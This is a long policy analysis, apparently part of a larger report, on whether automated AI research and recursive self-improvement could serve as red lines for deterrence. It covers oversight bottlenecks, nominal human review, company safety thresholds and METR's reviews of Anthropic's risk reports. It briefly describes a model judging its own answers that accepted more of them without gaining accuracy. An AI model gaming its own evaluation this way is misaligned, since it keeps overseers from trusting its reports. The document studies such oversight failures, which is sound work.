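Only the first column supports a threshold at exactly 100%. In the third, a laboratory gets two thirds of the maximum benefit at 90% automation and practically all of it at 98%, so it could stop at 98%, stay below the threshold and lose almost none of the benefit. The figures in that column are probably too high, since Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that experiments need. But the case for a sharp threshold at full automation depends on three uncertain conditions: AI is far faster than people, chips do not hold it back, and no amount of machine work can make up for missing human work.

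### When research begins to feed on itself

The calculations so far hold the AI's abilities fixed. In a real laboratory, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and these improve the software again. Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers use up the easy gains and later improvements take more effort. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

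Researchers express the balance between these two forces as a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Each time cumulative research effort on AI doubles, software quality doubles *r* times. "Quality" here means how much AI research labour a given stock of chips can supply.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. When software quality doubles, the laboratory does twice as much research per month. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, and so the same amount of time. If *r* is above 1, the next doubling takes less than twice as much research, and so less time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

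If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 0.8, the next two take 7.1 and 8.5 months, and progress slows. If *r* is 1.2, the next three take 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months, and progress keeps accelerating for as long as *r* stays there. The two paths eventually diverge widely, but they are almost alike at first. The change from 6 months to 5.3 is smaller than the earlier fall in the doubling time of METR's time horizons, from about seven months to about four, and that fall did not settle whether AI research had begun to speed itself up.

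While people still do part of the research, the feedback loop is weaker, because doubling software quality less than doubles research output. Progress becomes self-accelerating only if that doubling raises research output by more than 44% when *r* is 1.9, or by more than 78% when *r* is 1.2. Under the bottleneck formula, doubling the speed of an AI that already works 100 times as fast as people speeds up research by only 4% when 90% of the work is automated, and by 33% when 99% is. Progress would therefore become self-accelerating only once more than 99% of the work is automated, which again favours Hendrycks and Khoja.

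But better software also lets AI take on tasks that it could not do before, and Tadepalli's model includes this second effect. In the model, acceleration sustains itself only if efficiency (the AI labour that each chip supplies) grows fast enough and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. Rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other, because a vast AI workforce would still have to wait for a few people to do the remaining tasks, and automating more tasks without raising efficiency would spread the same chips over more work.

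In this model, the automated share of research approaches 100% without ever reaching it, but runaway progress is still possible. A rival whose red line was full automation would therefore never see it crossed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also find that in their model, automating research tasks offsets diminishing returns and strengthens the benefits that research in one field brings to others.

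Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and those for the automated share at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Runaway progress requires both to exceed 1, which happened in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is improving, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Runaway progress occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

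Chan and colleagues cite higher estimates from Ho and Whitfill, which put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. They judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the point where this acceleration would start, though the newest systems are probably getting close. In a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and they recommend experiments as the best way to improve them.

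There may therefore be a sudden change when the returns pass 1, and premise 2 may be false as a claim about what happens. But governments may not be able to use that change as a trigger, because they would have to know the value of the returns, which specialists put anywhere from below 0.5 to above 2.5. Even access to the laboratory might not be enough, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found several plausible readings of much of the internal evidence.

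### The gradualists and the case for rapid acceleration

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early account of gradual research automation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI research is a set of tasks that developers can automate one by one with separate AI services. Each service helps developers build better ones, so the research process as a whole improves itself even though no single system does. People had often imagined self-improvement as a single AI agent rewriting its own code.

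The step-by-step spread of coding tools fits this account. It also supports the objection, because at no point does a machine take charge of its own development. Still, Drexler expected research to accelerate and thought its automation could become nearly complete. A rival could face the danger that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes even if the "fleet" of self-directed AI researchers that Hendrycks gives as a red line never existed.

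More recent sceptics point to what agents cannot yet do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for Epoch AI, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, compare research to an orchard where AI can reach apples only up to a certain height. In one benchmark, an agent made a program 142 times faster, but did so by replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard, optimised library. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, two changes from AI systems saved about 1% each, while Muon, a new training method, gave a 21% speedup.

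If AI can solve only the easier research problems, it gives research a single boost, and then the pace falls back to that of the people working on the harder ones. This argues against runaway progress only if the difficulty of the problems AI can solve stays the same. OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, so AI is clearly becoming able to do harder work of some kinds. It is less clear whether AI is also getting better at producing new ideas, because agents improve fastest on tests that a computer can mark.

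The case for rapid acceleration relies more on how many AI systems could do research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, estimates that the number of AI systems developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model becomes ten times cheaper and the stock of chips for running models grows 2.5 times. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

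Suppose that AI contributes 1% as much research effort as people do, and that this ratio grows 25-fold each year. After one year AI contributes 25% as much as people, and after two years more than six times as much. Total research effort rises by about a quarter in the first year and nearly sixfold in the second. The total changes suddenly, even though AI's contribution grows at a steady rate, because it is the sum of a fast-growing quantity and a slow-growing one. An observer who saw only the total might conclude that there had been a breakthrough in the second year.

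The calculation assumes that AI effort and human effort add up. Tadepalli rejects this assumption because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a task requires an ability that AI lacks, a million more copies won't supply it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long AI will remain unable to do such tasks, and data on what it can already do cannot settle that.

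Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, treat acceleration as a serious possibility but do not claim that it is certain. They calculate that once AI does expert-level research at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. Like MAIM's proponents, they warn that rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their paper by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments clarify how deterrence would apply in such a period, to avoid surprise escalation.

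Opinion also varies with where researchers work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff have seen more of the evidence, but they work for companies that benefit when people believe their systems are about to transform research.

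### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own research

Google DeepMind has published the clearest example of high automation with little acceleration. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved. AI was writing most of the company's production code by then. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

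The bottleneck formula makes this combination unsurprising. The Decoder mentions a complex code migration at Google that agents and developers completed six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. If coding took up a quarter of research time and all coding went six times faster, research as a whole would speed up by about 26%. A gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from the effects of extra chips or better management. In September, OpenAI similarly described agents as "meaningfully accelerating" its research but did not expect the overall pace to keep up with the growth in code and experiments.

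Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own. Recursive self-improvement here covered AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors.

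The interview and the October report can both be accurate. A laboratory can release models more often without making faster progress, and AI can be a major factor in recent gains while the overall speedup is still too small to count as significant. The research may also have accelerated during those weeks, though Google DeepMind has not named any event that marked such a change.

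## Where a line could be drawn along the path

Outsiders cannot measure whether a laboratory's AI research has become self-reinforcing, so a workable threshold would have to refer to more concrete facts about how the laboratory works. The history of coding agents suggests six candidates. A state could object once AI writes more than a stated share of a rival's code, once agents run experiments without approval, once AI systems choose the research questions, once nobody reviews the changes that go into the next model, once AI systems train a model from start to finish, or once the rival runs more than a stated number of AI systems as researchers.

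Four questions help to compare possible lines. Do the two sides of the line differ in kind or only in degree? Have developers already crossed it? Could a developer comply in name only, for instance by employing someone who approves everything? Could the danger, a lead that rivals cannot recover from, arise before anyone reaches the line?

### Code, experiments, questions and fleets

A line set at 90% of code written by agents would separate laboratories that work in much the same way, such as one at 89% and one at 91%. Anthropic had passed 90% by September 2026, yet in August none of its research ran without people. A developer could also stay below the line by changing which code it counts, as the dispute over Anthropic's throwaway scripts showed.

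A rule against unapproved experiments seems clearer, because a person either has to approve each run or doesn't. Developers have already crossed that line too. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, describes a research agent called AIDE² that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions, which also did better on tasks it had not seen before. A developer could nominally comply with the rule by having a manager approve a month's supply of chips and letting the agents decide how to use it. The rule would also catch much harmless work, such as an unattended agent comparing learning rates.

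Choosing the questions seems more central to research. In Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the rest. With today's models, Yang says, people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. But research questions vary in breadth. An agent asked for a better learning-rate schedule decides which schedules to try, and an agent asked for a better model also decides whether the schedule matters at all. Agents already settle the narrow questions. As they improve, people can give them broader instructions, and no particular breadth marks the point where an assistant becomes a researcher.

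A director who always picks the first of ten projects ranked by an AI would also be choosing in name only, because the AI would be choosing the research. Even a laboratory whose directors do choose could build a dangerous lead if they met once a week to set the direction and agents did everything else.

Hendrycks's example of a red line, thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, combines a number of AIs with a description of their work. The number alone is a poor line. OpenAI's agents logged 3.1 workdays for every human workday in August. An agent that runs around the clock logs three eight-hour workdays a day, so this is roughly one agent running continuously for each researcher. At that rate, a company with a few thousand researchers would have a few thousand agents, all under human direction. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen mentions OpenAI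 projections of hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. Counting them would be hard, because an agent that hands parts of a job to fifty others might count as one or as fifty-one. Five hundred capable agents may also achieve more than five thousand weaker ones.

The table sets these four candidates beside human review and start-to-finish training, which do better.

| Line | Kind or amount? | Crossed by late 2026? | Can a developer comply in name only? | Can the danger arrive first? |
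|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes a stated share of the code | Amount | Yes, at 90% | Yes, by changing which code it counts | Unlikely at 90% |
| Agents run experiments without approval | Kind | Yes | Yes, by approving a budget instead of each run | Unlikely |
| AI systems choose the research questions | Amount, because questions vary in breadth | For small questions only | Yes, by picking from an AI's list | Yes, if agents do everything else |
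| Nobody reviews changes to the next model | Kind | Not by any leading developer as a general practice | Yes, very easily | Yes, if reviewers cannot keep up |
| AI systems train a leading model from start to finish | Kind, once "leading" has a definition | No known case | Yes, by keeping people in one minor stage | Yes, through better software around an existing model |
| More than a stated number of AI researchers | Amount | Depends on the number and on what counts as one agent | Yes, by running fewer, better agents | Depends on how capable they are |

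### Human review and the nominal human

Scientists from several countries proposed a version of the review line at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Their version would bar AI systems from improving themselves or one another unless people had explicitly approved the change and helped to make it. The proposal is attractive because a laboratory where a person can refuse a change differs in kind from one where nobody can, and both sides can understand that difference without mathematics.

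Leading developers still appear to be on the permitted side. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a November survey of progress towards self-improving AI, reports that only 11.9% of code changes at Google involved very little human interaction. Der Spiegel's article reports that Anthropic's developers check AI-written code line by line, because the AI too often makes up something that does not work. If they do, an engineer who spends the same hours on review as in 2024 now has an eighth of the time for each line, because the code merged per engineer has risen eightfold since then.

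Suppose a laboratory's agents propose 1,000 changes a day to the code, data and settings of its next model, and five people review them. Each reviewer gets 200 changes, which leaves 2.4 minutes per change in an eight-hour day with no breaks or rechecking. That may be enough time to check a corrected file name, but not to work out whether a new filter on the training data will make the finished model more likely to help with a cyberattack.

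If a proper review takes half an hour, the five reviewers can check 80 changes a day between them, or 8% of the total. The laboratory would need 63 reviewers to check every change. If the agents' output grew tenfold, the laboratory would need 625 reviewers, and the original five would have about 14 seconds for each change.

The reviewers might instead read a random 80 changes properly each day and approve the rest unread. If one change a day is dangerous, and they always recognise it when they read it, they have an 8% chance of catching it. They would need nine days for a better than even chance of catching at least one dangerous change, and by then eight or nine would have gone through.

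Throughout, the laboratory can truthfully report that a person approved every change. The nominal-human problem is that a threshold defined by the absence of human review would classify the laboratory as safe whether its reviewers spent half an hour or 14 seconds on each change. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out that the Beijing proposal leaves open what would make human approval meaningful.

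Competition makes the problem worse. A laboratory that reviews changes properly can move only as fast as its reviewers read, so it gives up much of the speed that made automation attractive, which a competitor can keep by reviewing in name only. The developers with the most to gain from automating research therefore have the strongest reason to keep human approval as a formality.

AI systems could help with the review by reading all 1,000 changes and passing the 80 most important to people, but they would then decide what people see, and they may share the weaknesses of the system whose work they check. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model learned by competing against itself while also judging its own answers. The model accepted more and more of its answers, while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. A reviewer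 who relied on its judgments would have approved a long series of changes that did not improve accuracy.

Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese commentary on how to regulate self-improving AI, proposes that no single system should be able to suggest, evaluate and adopt a change, and that people should approve every major change. This would limit the damage from a faulty evaluator. People would also have fewer decisions to make, provided someone can tell which changes are major. The size of an edit may not show this, because changing two lines in a program that generates training data may produce millions of documents that nobody reads.

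A government could also strengthen the line. It could require a minimum reading time for each change, though agents could then bundle a hundred edits into one change. Better still, inspectors could plant faulty changes among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. This would test whether human review makes a difference, and a laboratory could not pass by hiring people to approve changes without reading them. But the inspectors would have to choose a pass mark, and a laboratory that catches 80% of planted faults differs only in degree from one that catches 79%. The line would therefore be harder to evade but less sharp.

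### Training a successor from start to finish

A line could be drawn at the first leading model for which AI systems do all the development work. They would choose the model's design and size, gather and generate data, run the main training on a large cluster of chips, train the result further with rewards, and test it. A model's training is easier to name in a threat than the daily flow of code edits because it has a start date and a finish date.

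AI systems already help with several of these stages. According to Huxiu's July commentary, Google DeepMind in May 2025 announced AlphaEvolve, a system that generates candidate algorithms and keeps the best, and applied it to AI training and chip design. OpenAI said in February 2026 that early versions of its GPT-5.3-Codex model had helped to monitor and debug that model's own training. In an experiment described in Huxiu's November survey, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) edited its own parameters. Its score on unseen mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it kept improving for eight consecutive rounds. Smaller models either did not improve or made themselves worse. The survey, which covers work up to 21 November 2026, concludes that nobody has yet automated the whole loop.

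The line needs the word "leading", because agents routinely train small models as experiments and no state would go to war over those. Someone then has to decide how large a model must be to count, most likely by setting a limit on the computing used to train it. So this line also includes an amount, but governments can state it in advance and measure it in the same units everywhere.

A more serious difficulty is that developers could evade the definition. If AI systems do everything except choose the mixture of training data, they have not trained the model from start to finish, even if that choice matters little. A government could tighten the definition by forbidding AI systems to do more than, say, four of the five stages, but developers would then argue over what counts as a stage.

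A better approach is to name one step that people must continue to do themselves. The best candidate is the decision to begin the main training run, because it comes up so rarely. Suppose a laboratory trains four leading models a year and has the same five reviewers decide whether to approve each run. Over 220 working days they have 8,800 hours between them, or 2,200 hours for each model, compared with 2.4 minutes for each change in the earlier example. They could study the design, question the staff, run their own tests on smaller models and refuse approval. They might still approve a design they did not understand, but not for lack of time.

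A line at the start of the training run also helps a state that wants to prevent a successor rather than punish its completion. Main training runs can last three months or more, which would give a rival some time to object, whereas a line at the end of training would come too late to prevent it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar margin for an American project under government control. Technical staff would have to report dangerous capabilities at a lower level than the one at which work must stop, and the project's board would set red lines on how much authority AI systems have over research.

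This version of the line still misses progress that doesn't need a new leading model. Much of an agent's ability comes from its harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Huxiu's November survey describes a system called ELITE that improved its harness and raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model. A fleet of research agents could improve in the same way for months between training runs. It is uncertain how far harness improvements can go. If they can't go far, human approval of each large run is the best of the six lines. But if they can go far enough to give one state a decisive lead, that state could gain it without anyone crossing the line.

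### Published definitions and scales

Clymer and colleagues made the most careful attempt to define thresholds for automated research. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its authors work at both Western and Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and Fudan universities. This mix matters because deterrence requires the United States and China to understand a definition the same way.

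A laboratory reaches Threshold One when agents "automate most internal research and engineering", meaning that it would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers. Assuming that half the staff do half the work, this happens when agents make the staff about twice as productive. The median estimate among Anthropic's research staff was that agents made them four times as productive. If the true figure was above two, the company had already crossed Threshold One by March 2026, though nobody could identify the day it happened.

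Threshold Two concerns what the agents are able to do. A laboratory crosses it if its agents could quickly improve themselves or other AI systems to the point of causing a catastrophe, with little computing and little help. Clymer and colleagues give each part a rough meaning:

- "Rapidly" means within about a year.
- A catastrophe means disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people.
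- "Little compute" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time.
- "Little human assistance" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could provide.

A laboratory could cross Threshold Two without starting any such process, because the definition depends only on what would happen if the laboratory started one. The surest way to find out whether it had crossed would be to let the agents try. Clymer and colleagues also say that nobody may ever reach this threshold, if cheap and rapid improvement through software alone is impossible.

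Clymer and colleagues suggest three indicators for Threshold One: how much code agents write on their own, how far agents can do tasks that would take a human researcher weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. For Threshold Two they add the pace of improvement in algorithms, controlled trials of how much agents help employees, and scores on tests of dangerous abilities. They set no value for any of these indicators and propose no specific metric for Threshold Two, because they do not think anyone can specify the right evidence in advance. They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A deterrence threshold has to be a trigger, so a government that borrowed these definitions would have to decide what evidence would lead it to act.

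*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by thirty-five Chinese researchers, ranks systems by how much of the improvement process the AI controls. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), the scale has five levels. At Level 1 the AI carries out upgrades that people designed, and at Level 2 it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3 it also decides what the model learns next, and at Level 4 it decides how the model adapts after release. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself.

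Level 5 would make a poor red line because researchers had crossed it before the scale existed. The paper sorts 491 published studies into the five levels and places 5.9% of them, about 29 studies, at Level 5. Most of the danger must therefore depend on something the scale does not record, such as how capable the system is and how many copies of it are running. Level 5 also does not mean research without people, who may still set the goals, protect the tests and veto releases. Nor was Level 5 intended as a limit. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the researchers were exploring self-improvement as a way to tackle the rising cost of developing AI.

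Huxiu's July commentary also uses five tiers, but attaches a rule to each. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra restriction. Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs. Systems that form their own hypotheses face limits on resources and compulsory outside testing, and those that do most of the research need a special licence and continuous audits. For the top tier, the commentary proposes banning unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement and requiring joint international assessment of every experiment. This design suits a gradual process better than a single line does, because placing a laboratory one tier too high or too low has modest consequences. But it relies on a regulator's inspectors and licences, which a rival state does not have.

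In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which opens a series for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Jackson also asks which configurations, or ways of dividing the work between people and AI systems, call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations is a sensible way to start, since the same agent can be a routine tool in one laboratory and close to an independent researcher in another.

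### The dispute over recursive self-improvement

The vagueness of the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is a problem. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts how the term spread widely on social media in mid-2026, after Anthropic reported how much of its code Claude was writing. It has since become about as vague as "artificial general intelligence", which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had rejected as a threshold.

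Lermen defends the narrowest definition, which follows what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky meant in 2008: an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, with insight into how that algorithm works. Today's systems lack that insight. They adjust data and settings and see what happens, much as human researchers do, and they often work on other models instead of themselves. Lermen still expects this kind of automation to speed up AI development substantially and end in a loss of human control, so the narrow definition is not meant as reassurance. But a threshold based on it would leave out almost everything laboratories now do. The 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own parameters comes closer than most systems to meeting it.

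Among the broader definitions, Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. The process must repeat, but the AI need not understand itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts arrangements that combine people, agents and automated tests as recursive self-improvement, if each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. It reserves "autonomous" self-improvement for cases where AI does much of the work under limited human direction, and requires anyone using the term to state how much people are involved and where. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) measures a related quality, "loop closure", by the extent to which a system sets its own tasks, gets feedback and adopts changes without outside intervention. The last two definitions describe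 the present situation well and make the line a matter of degree.

Chen and colleagues offer a definition that a system either meets or does not. They distinguish a system that has become better at its tasks from one that has become better at producing improvements, and only the second is distinctively recursive. A swap test can separate the two: researchers give the earlier and later versions of the improvement procedure the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors they produce. If the later version produces the better successor, the system has become better at producing improvements.

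This is probably the clearest difference in kind on the path, but few researchers have tested for it. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, but only 4 of those compared the earlier and later procedures with identical starting points and equal budgets. According to Huxiu's September survey, nobody had shown that the improved versions of AIDE² from its eight-day run were better at making further improvements. If researchers with full access to their own systems seldom establish this, a foreign government could hardly rely on it as the trigger for an attack.

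The name of OpenAI's "RSI Index" adds to the confusion. As the same survey explains, the index measures how well a model can take part in AI research, for example by debugging research systems or running experiments. It does not measure whether improvements lead to further improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for its predecessor GPT-5.5, but these scores are not percentages of progress toward recursive self-improvement.

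### What leaders and campaigners asked of governments in September 2026

Governments began to discuss thresholds before these definitions were settled. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that on 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". In September a group of national leaders jointly called for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland.

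The leaders ask companies for compulsory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not define any capability threshold or mention automated research. The response they suggest to a crossing is a meeting of states, which is much milder than the sabotage that MAIM's proponents have in mind.

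The list published on 21 September had 22 names, including the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, the president of the European Commission and three foreign ministers. More joined, and within days campaigners counted more than 27 heads of state and government. Nobody on the original list represented the United States or China, whose laboratories a deterrence threshold would mainly concern.

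AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued on 24 September with The Future Society and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely, and to establish "a common, independently verified threshold". It calls for negotiations to begin at once on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. It does not specify what the threshold should be or which of the many meanings of recursive self-improvement it uses.

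What governments had agreed to would depend on how they defined recursive self-improvement. The three organisations write of the dangers of crossing a threshold, as if it still lay ahead. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement for the campaigning Future of Life Institute, repeated a request from the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk. He had asked countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, as if they were already using it. Such a limit could restrict much of what leading laboratories did in 2026 under Conitzer's broad definition, but would restrict almost nothing under Lermen's narrow one.

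AI Safety Connect and its two partners suggest that governments use the limits companies already set on their own automated research as a starting point for the common threshold. Companies now measure and judge their own compliance with these limits. Under the proposal, governments would give the measuring to someone else.

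## Thresholds AI companies set for themselves, and whether they could tell when they crossed them

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for extra precautions once their models reach stated levels of ability, including levels for automated AI research. These thresholds are the closest thing to a test of a red line for automated AI research, though under easier conditions than a state would face. A company chooses its own wording, sees all the evidence and has no adversary to convince. In 2026 Anthropic's rate of progress came close to the figure in its threshold, so the company had to decide whether it had crossed that threshold.

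### The three companies' definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for AI systems that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, first-rate research teams. For now, Anthropic assesses the threshold only for AI research. It would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

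Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress accelerated dramatically, provided two conditions were met. First, capabilities must advance twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as they ever did over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

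After crossing the threshold, Anthropic would delay development if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that would soon have one had made a strong case for its safety and Anthropic had not. Otherwise it could continue, with fuller logs of its AI development and stronger security among its planned precautions. If a risk report covered a model past the threshold and had significant redactions, an outside reviewer would have to see a nearly complete version and publish comments on it.

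OpenAI set two thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security in place. A model reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, a full generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

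Google DeepMind has one threshold for automation and another for acceleration. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model crossed the first if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost. It crossed the second if AI progress became substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. At either threshold, the framework called for better protection against theft of the model. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, which agrees with the company's October finding of no significant acceleration.

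A threshold based on speed needs a baseline and a way to tell why the speed changed. Epoch AI's index showed a 90% acceleration in April 2024, before coding agents could do much research, and this would nearly have triggered a rule that counted speed alone. Anthropic had good reason to ask about causes as well, but the cause of a speedup is harder to establish than its size.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

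Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, when it revised the policy it had published a year earlier. The threshold applied to systems that could significantly advance AI development. In the same revision, Anthropic turned an older threshold, for models able to copy themselves and adapt, into a "checkpoint" that leads only to further tests and preparation, because it no longer thought those abilities called for stricter safeguards.

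In March 2025 Anthropic split its research threshold into one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the research threshold in April and again in July, and the July version has no entry-level threshold.

In its July revision, Anthropic settled that "twice as fast" means twice the earlier pace of AI progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half that pace because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI tools brought it back up. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. The decision is sensible, and it would also suit a rival, who would fear the actual pace. But Anthropic reached it 21 months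 after first setting a threshold for AI research. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Mowshowitz expects any leading laboratory that technically crosses a threshold without apparent harm to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects a laboratory to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if the threshold's wording doesn't cover it. People who share a purpose can apply a rule this flexibly, but a government that has threatened a rival can't count on the rival to interpret the threat the same way.

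### The February and August risk reports

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the catastrophic risk from automated research at "very low". The company judged that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do long programming tasks to a high standard but was far from being able to automate research and development in any key field.

METR reviewed this part of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. A sample this small can easily miss a minority view. If one in ten staff had thought the model could replace a researcher,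 a random sample of 16 would have had about a 19% chance of including none of them.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. It still accepted that the risk was very low because, since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had run its own tests of the model and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field. Such evidence exists only for models that a company releases.

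By August, Anthropic's best model was Model 2, which it had not released and did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August report covers the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the company reworded the threshold. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, but it was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general index of ability, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress.

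According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

The private report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

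In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after the date in question. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months.

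A company's threshold works as intended if it gives warning while the risk is still low, but the same wording would make a bad trigger for an attack. A rival state that had adopted it might have attacked Anthropic in July over models that both the company and its reviewer considered unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

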